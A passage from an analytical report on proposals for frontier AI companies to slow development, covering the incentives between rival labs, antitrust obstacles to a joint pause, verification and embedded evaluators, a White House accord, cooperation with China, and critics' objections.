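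Other conduct fits a prisoner's dilemma better. Brin urged Google DeepMind to speed up after Anthropic previewed Mythos, and no company is known to have matched a rival's delay. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in a stag hunt over delays of a few weeks, but nothing they have done shows they would hold back for a year. Zuckerberg's position differs from both, because a leader who sees little danger gains nothing by waiting. One such company could make the others race too.

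### Competition law

Antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing on a slowdown even if they trusted one another. According to Miller, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how US antitrust law could stand in the way of a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

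Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

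The legal risk of a joint slowdown depends on its design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it, other developers should then pause work on similar models, and all of them should resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The table draws on Felstead's analysis of several ways to coordinate such a pause.

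| Arrangement | What holds it together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor, which triggers the pauses | Medium, since one company's failed test still holds back another |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | Their commitments to one another | High, since a court might condemn it automatically |
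| A law requires every company to stop | The government | Low, since the companies are obeying the law |

The features that make an agreement trustworthy, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, also make it easier to prove that the companies restrained trade.

The government could reduce the antitrust risk of a joint pause without a new law on AI. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could explain when they would accept a pause, but guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, so it suits joint safety testing better than an agreement to do less research.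 Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and protects the participants from antitrust claims.

A waiver could also protect ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Felstead wants only a narrow exception, and argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that policy could allow safety cooperation while keeping the core of competition law. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would largely avoid the dispute, since companies would not need to agree on anything. Competition law also does not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

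### Checking that rivals have slowed down

A company that promised to slow down could continue in secret. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips used for them have many other uses, and that whoever cheated could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. Fudan University notes that some AI work is also becoming less visible to outsiders. In May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to provide AI for the US military's classified networks. These agreements cover the use of models rather than their training, so they would complicate inspections but not prevent them.

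Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a solution to this problem within the United States. According to Mowshowitz, they still get less access than employees, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Verifying a slowdown might require less disclosure than a full safety review, since an evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to a waiting period without describing how it trained the model.

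Evaluators also have no power to punish a company that breaks its word. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November principles partly meet this objection by letting regulators block training.

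The choice of evaluator matters too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If that is correct, Accenture has a strong reason not to upset its client.

### The Trump administration and the accord

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet his administration's export controls had already led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, Fortune reported in July. Officials had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. The government can therefore hold back several rivals at once, which no company can do, but these measures restricted access to models and may not have slowed research.

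On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Still, it gives the companies a common public standard, and Amodei credits it with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

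Congress could go further. Lotz wrote in late November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

### China

An American law would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while maintaining its controls on chip exports. He is therefore asking China to cooperate on slowing down while the United States tries to keep it behind. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

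In September the two governments made a modest start by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. The channel could help them share warnings, but it would not let either side check the other's training runs.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in AI models would produce military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, American companies have more room to slow down than Amodei assumes.

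### What the critics say

Many critics think the proposals would protect the companies that make them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company that voluntarily accepts a rule gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative expects heavy regulation to crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, criticizes Amodei for saying a lot about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker.

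The objection applies to some measures more than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A waiting period most holds back the company whose newest models help its research most, which is probably the leader. Amodei would also exempt companies below the frontier, so start-ups could grow before the rules applied to them. But a new company would still face the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

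Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that any AI company can be trusted to restrain the industry when the company's moral concerns conflict with its interests. Anthropic called for a joint pause in June, three days after it filed confidentially to go public. The timing is a reason to distrust Anthropic's judgment of how much it can slow down alone, but it does not show that the dangers are imaginary.

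Other critics see no need to slow down. Fudan University reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June essay a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision, not AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that physical limits and the weaknesses of language models make runaway improvement unlikely. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no cause for concern. These critics were responding to the June essay, before the July break-ins and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Both developments weaken the case for complacency, but neither shows that AI can improve itself without people.

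A slowdown could also do harm by delaying the benefits of AI. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to many preventable deaths, so a slowdown is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of disaster enough to outweigh them.

Finally, some critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 km/h when he should stop the car. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and critically dangerous AI, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days.

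In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause immediately, quoting their companies' promises to stop if they could not make their models safe. None of them agreed to a general pause. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

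The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research now, followed by a treaty. Lifland argues that an American pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The plan relies on the American lead to provide that time. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, Amodei's estimate would give the United States perhaps six to 12 months to negotiate a treaty before they caught up.
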